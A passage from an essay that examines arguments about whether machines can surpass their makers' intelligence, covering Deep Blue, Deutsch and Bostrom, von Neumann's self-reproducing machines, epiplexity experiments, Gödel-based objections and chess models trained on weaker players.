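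Hofstadter also made the deflationist's mistake in reverse, inferring lower worth from less power rather than less power from lower worth. He told Kim that because people forget things, confuse them and contradict themselves, it almost felt as if machines would eclipse us "and rightly so". But we don't think a forgetful person matters less than one with an excellent memory, and it is hard to see why that should change when the one with the excellent memory is a machine.

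### Taking the word away

Hofstadter's remark about chess is an example of the habit Denning and Lewis described, of no longer calling a machine intelligent once engineers have built it. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* argues that Deep Blue has no more of a mind than a flowerpot. People need their minds to do arithmetic, but when a calculator does it we conclude that arithmetic can be done without one, and the article argues that we should conclude the same about chess. The philosopher John Searle told The Spokesman-Review that chess is mathematically trivial, since every position has a best move, and that a machine that plays it better than we do is no more important than a pocket calculator. He asked whether the computer worried that its wife was bored by the length of the games. Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, was willing to call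 what Deep Blue did thinking, because it discarded useless lines of play much as people do.

After Deep Blue won the rematch, the philosopher Tim van Gelder divided commentators into alarmists, who saw the first of an army of superhuman minds, and deflationists, who saw an overgrown cash register (*Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, 1997). IBM was among the deflationists. Although it had spent millions of dollars on the machine, the company advertised its limitations because it did not want the public to see IBM as Dr Frankenstein.

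Van Gelder thought that the deflationists were wrong about how the machine played. A chess position typically offers about 35 moves, so there are nearly three million billion possible sequences of ten moves, five by each side. Checking them all at 200 million a second would take more than five months, so the machine had to ignore most of them. Logic alone rules out many, because the opponent would never allow them, and for the rest the machine used rules of thumb that people had learned from long experience of chess. Van Gelder thought this knowledge contributed more to the result than speed did. That is debatable, but he only needs the weaker claim that speed without any selection would have lost.

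It is sometimes fair to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Hofstadter had made a definite prediction, and when it failed he learned that world-class chess doesn't require the rest of a mind. That was a real discovery, and it gave people a reason not to expect conversation from Deep Blue. But it is a cheat to then use the word to forecast what machines will do next, because a definition that drops each task once a machine can do it can't predict which job a machine is about to learn. Van Gelder still called Deep Blue intelligent, but he thought that common sense, the kind of intelligence an ordinary conversation needs, might take centuries, and ChatGPT came out 25 years later.

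It is unclear how common this habit is. Aaronson describes sceptics who called chess the pinnacle of human strategy until Deep Blue won, then said that of course a computer could play chess and moved on to Go. Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had recalled Hofstadter's old prediction, replied underneath that this was rewriting history. He wrote that everyone he had met outside IBM was astonished when its Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and that nobody was blasé about such victories afterwards, though people disagreed about what they implied. Aaronson vividly remembered the people he meant but conceded that other sceptics were different, and neither he nor Davis had counted how many people reacted each way.

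### Ordinary parts

In 1996, Drew McDermott told students in his university AI course that computers would need many more years to challenge the best chess players. A year later, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he rejected the usual excuse that Deep Blue had no intelligence because its calculations were blind. He agreed that it had at most a little intelligence, because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognize a chess piece, let alone pick one up.

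McDermott argues that any real explanation of intelligence has to refer to smaller pieces of behaviour that are not intelligent, because an intelligent piece would itself need explaining. So a successful explanation will always seem to have left the intelligence out. Suppose a grandmaster plays well by comparing the board with 10,000 positions he has studied. He isn't aware of the comparisons, so the right position "just occurs" to him and we call it insight. If a computer makes the same comparisons, we can watch it go through all 10,000, and we call it blind even though it arrives at the same move.

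By McDermott's reasoning, if explaining how something thinks proves that it isn't intelligent, then a complete neuroscience would prove that people aren't intelligent either. A deflationist who accepts this conclusion must also accept that unintelligent beings built the cathedrals and discovered quantum theory, so nobody could take comfort from hearing that a machine was unintelligent too.

People once faced a similar question about life. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin believed that the influence of living things on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry" of his day. If Anyone Builds It's *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, from the website of a book that warns against building superhuman AI, compares his view with what biologists found later. Muscles contract because fibres inside them slide past one another in response to signals from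 nerves, and discovering this did not make muscles any weaker.

The website predicts that intelligence will turn out to have ordinary parts, because science has repeatedly found ordinary parts in things that once seemed mysterious. This is probably right, but a list of solved mysteries leaves out the unsolved ones, and it doesn't show when engineers will reproduce intelligence or whether they will do it with today's methods.

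On whether understanding intelligence makes it less impressive, If Anyone Builds It quotes the physicist Richard Feynman. An artist friend had told him that scientists make a flower dull by taking it apart. Feynman could imagine the cells inside the flower and wonder why insects see its colours, and he thought this knowledge only added to it. "I don't understand how it subtracts," he said. This was his own taste, and Hofstadter's disappointment was just as sincere, but an explanation of the mind disappoints only someone who already thought its value lay in being inexplicable.

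### Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything

One can accept all of this and still think that machines will never be fundamentally cleverer than we are. David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, takes this view because he thinks people are *universal explainers*, meaning that we can understand anything that anyone could explain. In his view, a thinking machine would be one too, so it could be faster than us and remember more, but it couldn't understand a kind of thing that we can't.

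Deutsch made a two-part argument to Dwarkesh Patel in another podcast interview, *David Deutsch*. The first part, about hardware, is that a brain can run any program a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which people can remove by adding the same technology that made the machine faster. If some ability, such as falling in love, needed a special piece of brain that a person lacked, an artificial device could compute the signals that piece would have sent. The second part is about software, and whether there are concepts we could never grasp. Martin Rees, an astrophysicist, has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In a passage reproduced in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch answers that if more speed and memory would not remove our difficulty, Rees is claiming that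 the world cannot be explained, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

That answer is too quick, because something can be beyond one kind of mind without being supernatural. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees, and some things could be beyond us in the same way but have explanations that a different mind understands. Deutsch would say that we are universal explainers and chimpanzees are not, but he can't assume this, because it is what he set out to show. As one commenter in the forum discussion points out, we also can't test the claim by looking for thoughts that people are unable to think.

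The hardware half of Deutsch's argument supports his conclusion less than it seems to. He told Patel that one could probably put a human intellect into an ape by rearranging its neurons. If so, an ape's brain is good enough hardware, yet apes explain nothing. Whatever makes us universal must then be in the software, and Deutsch is more cautious about software. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and allows that other levels of universality could conceivably exist.

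Patel pressed Deutsch about differences among people. More than a fifth of Americans, he said, scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and could not do things like total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thought that nothing in their hardware prevented it. He compared them to a friend who would love to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, and said they could learn if they came to want different things and absorbed a different culture. Perhaps they could, but this is a very generous use of "could". His thesis might be true in that sense even if people still differed enormously in what they actually manage to understand.

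### Bostrom's case for better minds

Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a mind might be better than ours in quality, not just faster. He uses animals as evidence, since a chimpanzee that thought faster would probably still be unable to do physics. He also points to people who lack a particular ability, such as recognising a tune, but whose minds otherwise work normally. Most of us have that ability because our brains contain specialised circuits for it, and there may be equally useful abilities for which no human has the circuits.

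Deutsch could reply that an artificial device would supply any missing circuit. But that would concede most of Bostrom's point, because the person would have lacked the ability until someone fitted the device. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* accepts that a gradually improved version of himself might come to understand anything, but doubts that it could then explain what it knew to his present self. He couldn't have explained to his kindergarten self what group theory implies for semiconductors, even though the child could have learned to manipulate the symbols.

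To separate cleverness from speed, one could give people more time, as with the calculator's designer, and as much paper and teaching as they wanted. If the machine still produced explanations that they could not learn to follow, Bostrom would be right. If they always caught up eventually, Deutsch's view would gain support, though the next explanation might be the exception. The test is hard to apply because nobody knows how long to wait before declaring that people can't understand something.

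Checking each step of an explanation would also not show that people understood it, because someone can carry out a calculation without understanding it. Another commenter says that with an endless notebook and unlimited time he could compute a huge value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and have no idea what the result meant. A better test would be whether people could apply the explanation to a new case, or say what would change if one of its assumptions were false.

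Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine a future model that solved quantum gravity, an unsolved problem in physics, and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would convince him the model had general intelligence. Such a model would not settle his disagreement with Bostrom, because physicists might understand the solution once they saw it.

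### What universality leaves out

Deutsch admitted to Patel that there are problems nobody could solve in the age of the universe. His example was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 21 cities there are more than a billion billion possible trips. A person who tried one every second would need about 39 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe, while a machine that tried a trillion a second would finish in two weeks. In practice nobody solves the problem this way, because mathematicians have found methods that skip nearly all the trips. Deutsch could fairly say that explanation mattered more than speed here, though finding such methods also takes time.

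Hofstadter guessed that a language model might do in one second what took him an hour. At that rate, forty years of thinking would take four days. Such speed could matter to a patient who will die in March of a disease that people wouldn't understand until June. Deutsch replies that we could use the same technology to speed up our own thinking, but Patel doubted that this would be easy, and universality doesn't guarantee that we would manage it in time. Deutsch and Bostrom both allow that a machine could be much faster than we are and remember far more, so their disagreement matters less than it first appears to when we ask what a machine could do this year.

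### Is the human level a natural maximum?

John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, has about as unflattering a view of the human mind as any deflationist. *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) describes the mind as a bundle of "idiot savants", specialised programs that are each brilliant at one thing, such as judging distances or reading faces, and stupid about the rest. Evolution kept the programs that fitted inside a brain and helped our ancestors leave descendants. But it has tried only a tiny part of all possible programs, so Tooby thinks engineers could build others that detect relationships no creature has ever perceived. If he is right, that also gives Bostrom a reason to expect machines to have abilities that nobody has.

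Tooby's claim that general intelligence would not appear just because computers grew larger has held up less well. Aaronson observes that GPT-2 and GPT-4 differed mainly in how much computing power and data went into them, yet GPT-2 struggled with grade-school mathematics while GPT-4 could probably pass most undergraduate courses in mathematics and science. Davis doubted that GPT-4 could pass those courses. Tooby could reply that a large network trained on many subjects develops many specialised programs of its own, but engineers still did not have to design those programs one at a time.

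Pim Haselager, a researcher in cognitive science and AI, goes further and uses AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, to argue that human genius is nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence (Haselager (2024), in *From Angels to Artificial Agents?*). The program shows that the best human players were not close to the limit in Go, which many people would have found hard to believe, but one board game can't establish the same for intelligence as a whole. Haselager also holds that AI systems have become smart without understanding anything. This could be a good reason not to admire them, or not to let them make decisions unsupervised, but it doesn't limit how smart they can become.

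If the mind is a computation, a machine could in principle do whatever a mind does. This does not imply that minds do less than we thought or are worth less. But we would lose the argument that nothing could be cleverer than a human because our brains contain something no machine could have. There may be better arguments. A machine that learns from human examples might be unable to get far beyond them, and some questions might have too little evidence for any mind to answer, but neither limit would depend on whether thinking is mechanical.

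## What mathematics allows a machine to gain over its maker

In a 1948 lecture, John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine more complicated than itself. He pointed out that animals have young as complex as themselves, and that over long periods of evolution simple organisms have had complicated descendants. Both facts conflict with an argument he found plausible, that a machine must be more complicated than anything it builds. The argument is that if machine *A* can build machine *B*, then *A* must contain a complete description of *B* as well as the equipment to read the description and carry it out.

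A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare poses the same puzzle with a car factory. The factory has to be more complex than the car, because it needs the instructions for the car plus the robots and tools to build it. By that reasoning, no factory could build a factory like itself, let alone a better one.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann's interest in self-reproducing machines was partly practical. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he hoped that reproduction and evolution would eventually yield machines complex enough to solve hard problems in science and engineering. He designed a machine with three units and a tape. The building unit can build any machine described on the tape, the copying unit duplicates the tape, and the control unit controls when the other two act. If the tape describes these three units, the machine builds a second set of them and gives it a copy of the tape, so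 the new machine can do the same.

Von Neumann's design uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, so the tape does not have to describe itself. If it did, the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on for ever. The same method works in English. Anyone who obeys the following instruction will write down the instruction itself: Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

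The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a general theorem of this kind in 1938. For any computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another, there is a program *e* that does exactly what its transformed version *f*(*e*) does. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives von Neumann's machine from this theorem by letting *f* turn a description into a procedure for building the machine described. A machine can therefore build its equal without contradiction, even though, as *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* observes, writing the machine's description would seem to require the finished machine.

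The offspring could become more complicated than the parent. Suppose the tape also describes an extra device, *D*, which does some other job. *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* works through what happens if an accident changes this description into that of a different device, *D*′. The parent builds a child that has *D*′ and gives it a copy of the altered tape, so the child's descendants will have *D*′ too. *D*′ could be more complicated than *D*, because the copying unit can copy the description of any machine.

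Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity can build only simpler ones, but machines above it can build their equals and even their superiors. He did not say where that level lies, and he admitted that nobody had clearly formulated the idea of "complication". His own detailed design, including its tape, would have filled about 200,000 squares of a grid, and forty years passed before anyone ran even a simplified version on a computer. Copying alone requires a much simpler design. Langton's *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* describes a small loop that reproduces itself but cannot build arbitrary machines.

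The design refutes the claim that a machine can never build one more complicated than itself. It assumes a supply of ready-made parts and leaves out fuel and repairs, so it is far from a factory that could reproduce in the real world. Software easily meets the design's main requirement, since any computer can copy a program without understanding it.

But a more complicated machine need not be a cleverer one. A machine that added a thousand random switches to its offspring would make something with more parts that was no better at anything. For the offspring to be cleverer, something has to favour the changes that help. Nils Aall Barricelli, who ran the first computer experiments in artificial evolution at von Neumann's institute in 1953, noticed a related difficulty. In his earliest simulations, worked out by hand, whole numbers copied themselves along a row of squares and sometimes mutated.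 He complained that however often they mutated, they "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby, and groups of numbers began to reproduce together.

In later experiments, Barricelli made groups that competed for the same place in the computer's memory play a simple game called Tac Tix for it. The proportion of groups that played with some skill rose in several runs, but not in all, and in at least one run a parasite evolved and stopped the improvement. Their skill was slight, but Barricelli had not told the groups which moves were good. Selection depended on the results of games, as it did with Ashby's random variations in chess. According to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), no one built self-reproducing organisms in a grid world like von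 Neumann's that truly evolved by spontaneous variation and natural selection until 1999.

A machine could also improve itself by proof instead of by accident. In Serious Science, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes his Gödel machine, a program that searches for proofs about itself. It rewrites its own code only when it has proved, from its axioms, that the new version will earn more reward in the same time. The proof must also establish that searching for another rewrite would not be better, so Schmidhuber can show that the change is the best one overall and not just a local improvement. This depends on two assumptions, that the axioms correctly describe the machine and its surroundings, and that useful proofs are short enough to find. Both could hold in a small artificial world. Nobody has axioms from which to prove that a change will make a language model give better medical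 advice, so developers try the change and measure the results.

### Two bounds on information

Von Neumann's threshold concerns complexity. One might still argue that a machine cannot *know* more than its maker put into it, and two mathematical results seem to support this.

One of them, the data-processing inequality, comes from information theory. Suppose that *Y* contains some information about an unknown *X*, and that a machine computes *Z* from *Y* alone. Then *I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*), where *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the average number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. For example, let *X* be one of eight equally likely cards, four red and four black. The uncertainty is three bits, because three yes-or-no questions will identify the card. If *Y* is the card's colour, knowing it removes one bit and leaves four possible cards. A machine given only the colour cannot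 narrow these down further, however it processes that information.

By the data processing inequality, a machine trained only on a teacher's examples cannot contain more information about a subject than the examples do. But it may be able to use that information in ways the teacher can't. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler worked out from his records that Mars moves in an ellipse. If Kepler used nothing else, his ellipse contained no information about Mars that was not already in the records, yet he knew something about Mars that Brahe never did.

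The inequality also applies only if the machine gets everything it knows from *Y*. A base model nearly meets this condition, but its *Y* is the writing of millions of people, who together know far more than any one of them. The inequality therefore allows transcendence, in which a learner outdoes the best of its teachers. A machine that plays games, runs programs or takes measurements gets information from outside *Y*, so it does not meet the condition.

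The other bound uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity *K*(*x*) of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a one-line program will print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. If a program *f* turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*), then

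*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*,

where the constant *c* does not depend on *x*. The reason is simple. One way to describe the output is to give the program and its input, so the shortest description can't be much longer than that.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these bounds fit AlphaZero badly. The program taught itself chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. It started with the rules and a training procedure, both easy to describe, and ended up with superhuman ability and megabytes of information in its weights. According to both kinds of information theory, it learned next to nothing. A player who could calculate without limit would indeed have had nothing to learn beyond the rules.

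### A perfect player that nobody could run

A program that plays chess perfectly would be quite short. It would search like a classic chess program but follow every line to the end of the game, so it would not need a formula for scoring positions. A good student could write it in a few days.

A program that searched every line of play in chess would take too long to run. With about 35 legal moves in each position, there are roughly 10¹²³ possible games of 80 moves, counting both sides. A computer checking a trillion positions a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁰. Some methods skip lines of play that one side would never allow, but at best they halve the exponent, which leaves about 10⁶² lines to check.

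A program that plays chess perfectly has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than many programs that play badly, and its code is far shorter than AlphaZero's weights. The Kolmogorov bound holds for every chess program but doesn't limit how well any of them can play. High complexity isn't evidence of skill either, since a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity and can't play chess at all.

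Someone who writes a program to search every possible line of play in chess might still be a weak player. AlphaZero learned things it could use in the time available, such as what the pieces are worth in different positions and which plans tend to work. Its designers supplied none of this knowledge, which took thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips to acquire.

A similar problem arises in measuring how much a self-reproducing machine contributes to its own reproduction. The shortest description of machinery that could replace the parent's may just be a program that searches for such machinery, so *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) measures the length of the shortest *proof* that some replacement would work. A proof is needed because a test run can confirm that a machine has made a thousand copies, but not that it can make any number of them.

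Turing proved that no general method can solve the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given program will ever stop. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, thinks the underlying lesson is that people can build technologies they understand too poorly to predict.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and his co-authors wanted a measure of information that would count what AlphaZero learned. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, and it depends on how much computing the learner can do.

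Take some data *X* and a time limit *T*. Now consider all the programs that can estimate, within the time limit, how probable any possible data would be. Each program *P* has a cost in bits with two parts. One is the length of the program, |*P*|. The other is the average number of bits it takes to record the data with the help of the program's predictions, 𝔼[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)], which is small if the predictions are good. Let *P*\* be the program with the lowest total cost. Then

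*S*ₜ(*X*) = |*P*\*| and *H*ₜ(*X*) = 𝔼[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)].

*S*ₜ is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this much time can find and use. *H*ₜ, the time-bounded entropy, is the amount that still looks random to that learner. A list of coin tosses has hardly any epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a very short one that gives heads and tails equal chances. A string that repeats 01 also has hardly any, because a short program predicts all of it. English text has a lot of structure and also a lot that nobody could predict.

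How much information a string contains can depend heavily on the learner's time limit. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed of *k* bits into a longer string of *n* bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed, so for them the string contains only *k* bits of randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove that it contains nearly *n* bits for a learner with a realistic time limit. For such a learner, the output therefore contains more information than the input, even though the program is deterministic. But the added information is not useful, because the string has almost no epiplexity.

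Their proofs about structure are much weaker. They show that the epiplexity of some data grows without limit as the data get longer, but they guarantee only logarithmic growth and give no example. They also assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but too hard to reverse in practice. Modern cryptography relies on the same assumption, but nobody has proved it. The evidence that computation creates useful structure therefore comes mainly from experiments.

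To estimate epiplexity, the researchers trained neural networks on different kinds of data. A network's loss measures how badly it predicts, and it falls as the network learns. The area between the falling loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of how much the network has learned. A more rigorous method is to train a student network on examples from a teacher network and count the bits needed to specify those examples, given what the student already predicts. The rough estimate is typically several times larger than the rigorous one, but the two mostly rank data sets similarly, so comparisons between data sets are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

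With these tools, the researchers addressed three propositions that follow from classical information theory but seem to conflict with what happens when machines learn.

The first is that a deterministic process cannot create information. The test used cellular automata, the kind of grid world that von Neumann used, reduced to a single row of 64 cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule decides each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. The networks saw the starting row and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Rule 15 makes simple repeating patterns, which the networks learned almost at once. Rule 30 makes patterns that look random, and the networks made no progress on them. With rule 54, the networks improved slowly throughout training and absorbed much more structure than with either of the other rules. All three rules take the same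 space to write down, so the length of a rule doesn't determine how much there is to learn from its results.

The second proposition is that the order of the data makes no difference. In classical theory, learning *X* and then *Y* gives the same total information as learning *Y* and then *X*. The researchers took game records from Lichess, an online chess site, and wrote each one in two ways. They trained some networks on the moves followed by the final position, so predicting the position required only keeping track of the pieces. They trained others on the final position followed by the moves, so these networks had to predict the moves that led to it. This was harder, and the networks acquired more structure. After further training on new tasks, both kinds did about equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but those trained with the position first were considerably better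 at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The order therefore affected what the networks learned from the same games. But this comparison covers only two tasks, and Finzi and colleagues warn that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

The third proposition, the most important for the maker's limit, is that a model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced them. The researchers remark that from this alone one might reasonably conclude that a model trained on human data could not surpass human intelligence. They answer that predicting something can take more skill than producing it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a murder mystery that names the murderer near the end. The author may have picked the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards, but a model can predict the name only by working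 it out from the clues.

An experiment with random sequences tested this. A program wrote sequences of eight symbols, using a table of how likely each symbol was to follow another, and drew up a new table for each sequence. The network saw part of the table and had to predict the sequence, estimating the hidden probabilities from the symbols it had already seen. The program that wrote the sequences never did this estimation. The network learned to do it, and its final loss matched the theoretical best for a learner that used both the visible part of the table and such estimates. In a harder version with rule 30, the researchers hid some cells of the starting row. The networks again learned to make the best possible predictions, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

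The last of these experiments repeats the lesson of the chess program, that a learner needs to know very little if it has enough computing to do the exhaustive calculation, and needs knowledge otherwise. The researchers trained two kinds of network to predict what rule 54 would produce after many steps. The first kind had to give the final row directly. These networks learned about patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide, and they learned more such facts with more computing. The second kind could write out the rows in between. With little computing, these networks did worse than the first kind, but beyond a certain point they suddenly did better, and the structure they contained fell sharply. They had probably learned the rule itself and were applying it repeatedly.

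Epiplexity assumes that the learner has limited computing power, as every machine and person does. The classical bounds are limits on learning only for a learner with unlimited computing power. But a learner can contain more structure than its source without being better than its source. The networks that learned about colliding patterns did not predict rule 54 better than running the rule would, and the writer of the murder mystery already knew who did it. The experiments remove a mathematical objection to machines that surpass their teachers, but none of them compared a machine with a person.

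### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some people claim to have proved that machines cannot even equal us. The best-known argument relies on the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* for any formal system that includes basic arithmetic. In effect, *G* states that the system cannot prove *G*. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true.

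In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this to argue that minds are not machines. He reasoned that for any machine, we can construct its *G* and see that it is true, though the machine can't prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a similar argument and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer could simulate.

The weak point in Lucas's argument is the claim that we can see that *G* is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that *G* is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To go further, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody has a reliable way to know this about a system complicated enough to rival a human mind. Turing had already answered this kind of argument briefly in 1950. He accepted that every particular machine has such limits, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect is free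 of them. It also matters which human we have in mind, since most people could not construct a Gödel sentence. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who asks what sort of machine, what outputs and what sort of human such comparisons involve.

Gödel's theorem can be used to design machines that prove theorems their makers cannot. Suppose a theorem-proving program writes a successor that has the same axioms plus one stating that those axioms are consistent. If the original axioms are true, the successor can prove everything its parent could, and also the parent's Gödel sentence *G*, which the parent couldn't. The successor can write its own successor in the same way, and so on without end. But this does not make the later programs more intelligent in any ordinary sense. The parent wrote the new axiom without discovering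 anything, and its successor is no better at finding proofs that a mathematician would want.

The theorem applies to a machine only if we treat everything the machine asserts as the output of a consistent formal system. Language models and people do not fit this description, because they contradict themselves. Even if Lucas were right about *G*, a machine could still surpass every mathematician at everything except recognising that *G* is true.

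### Complex systems and intractable learning

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith base their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* on a different kind of mathematics. Rapaport reconstructs their main argument as follows.

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
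4. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough.
5. Therefore human-level machine intelligence, and anything beyond it, is impossible.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, objects that Landgrebe and Smith establish the fourth step only for the kinds of mathematics we have now. They write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", but to prove impossibility, as they claim to, they would have to show that no other type could exist. Rapaport also doubts that they have considered all the known types. They list only three kinds of logic that a computer can handle, and he names several more, including one that researchers at his and Smith's university had studied for about forty years. A textbook they cite on complex systems explicitly rejects the idea that such systems are beyond understanding.

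The argument depends more on its second step. Rapaport distinguishes simulation, which produces the same results as the original, from emulation, which also goes through the same internal steps. Artificial intelligence usually needs only simulation, which does not have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that comes with mathematical proof, which human drivers do not have. They also argue that we cannot build a machine to hold conversations because we cannot build a model that predicts what people will say. Rapaport asks why prediction should be necessary, since people often have no idea what a friend is about to say and still manage to reply.

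Actual machines do not fit the second step either. Deep Blue did not contain a model of Kasparov's brain, and language models learn from text, not recordings of neurons. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that neither has general intelligence, but then they need a reason to believe that only an emulated brain could have it, and the mathematics of complex systems does not give one.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies in learning. They imagine an engineer who can sample what people do in various situations and wants a method that turns the samples into a program of limited size. The program only has to do noticeably better than chance at behaving as a person might. They prove that no efficient method can always produce such a program, unless most computer scientists are wrong about a central conjecture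 in their field. They conclude that nobody will create human-like intelligence this way, however much data and computing power is available.

Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof assumes, without justification, that human behaviour could follow any pattern at all, including patterns contrived to defeat a learner. The travelling salesman problem is also intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but mathematicians routinely find the shortest route through the cities on a real map. In Guerzhoy's view, anyone repairing the proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and take account of which patterns a particular learning system learns easily, because a system may do well with the data that people actually produce even if it fails with most conceivable data.

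Nobody has shown that human behaviour is easy to learn either, so van Rooij and her colleagues may be right about particular abilities. But their theorem is about making a machine behave like a person, and a machine could design drugs or prove theorems better than its makers without doing so.

### No free lunch

Sceptics also appeal to David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all possible problems, every algorithm does equally well, so one that does better than another on some problems must do correspondingly worse on the rest. This seems to imply that no machine could be more intelligent than everything else in general, just as no animal could be the fittest in every environment.

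A small example shows why such theorems are true. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of three objects, which makes eight possible rules. A learner sees the right answers for the first two objects and has to guess the third. Exactly two of the eight rules fit the answers it has seen, and one gives 0 for the third object while the other gives 1. If all eight rules are equally likely, every learner will be right half the time, however clever it is.

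The example also shows that the theorem assumes all possible problems count equally. In a world like that, nobody could learn anything. You could drop a cup a thousand times and have no reason to expect it to fall the next time. Our world has regularities, and a learner that looks for them will do better than one that doesn't. If the theorem ruled out machines more capable than people, it would also rule out people more capable than lizards.

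A sceptic can give up the theorem and keep the more modest idea that improving at some tasks usually means getting worse at others. This is close to what Kelly says about engineering trade-offs. The idea is reasonable, and any mind of limited size must face such trade-offs eventually, but it gives no reason to think the trade-offs become severe just above the human level. Human brains had to fit through a birth canal and run on what our ancestors could hunt and gather, while the designer of a machine can add more chips. Nor does a machine have to be the best at everything to be cleverer than its makers. A specialised chess program may always beat a general one, but the general program could still beat the people who built it, and it could run the specialised program when needed.

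## Experiments with learners trained by weaker teachers

It is mathematically possible for a learner to outdo its teachers, but only experiments can show whether real learners do. Chess suits such experiments well because online players have ratings. A researcher can train a model only on games by players up to a certain rating, then test whether it plays better than any of them.

### Learning chess from weak players

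In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) started with about a billion human games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They made three sets of games, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained a small language model on each. They called the models ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500.

Each ChessFormer learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, which looks like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Its input did not include the board position, the rules or the players' ratings. Training only made the model better at predicting what the players had done, including their blunders. The records included the results, but training did not favour winning moves.

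The researchers rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three weakened levels of Stockfish, a leading chess program. They had already estimated the ratings of these levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by playing them against programs that imitate human players of known strength. A ChessFormer that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, though another passage in the paper puts ChessFormer 1000 nearer 1450. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 can expect about 95 percent of the points against a player rated 1000, so ChessFormer 1000 was much stronger than anyone it had learned from. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap. The ratings are indirect, since the models never played people, but the margins of error are around 50 points, about a tenth of the gap between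 ChessFormer 1000's rating and its cap.

### Exact copying and majority votes

The two successful models beat their teachers only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how a program chooses among a model's predictions. A language model gives every possible continuation a probability. At temperature 1, the program picks each continuation with that probability. At any other temperature τ, it first raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one move is four times as probable as another, the program picks it four times as often at temperature 1, 16 times as often at 0.5, and about a million times as often at 0.1. Close to zero, it almost always picks the most probable move.

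At temperature 1, a perfect imitator cannot beat its best teacher. Zhang and colleagues prove this for *k* teachers who face the same positions and contribute equally to the records. The imitator plays each move with the average of the teachers' probabilities, so its expected score is

*R* = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ) / *k*,

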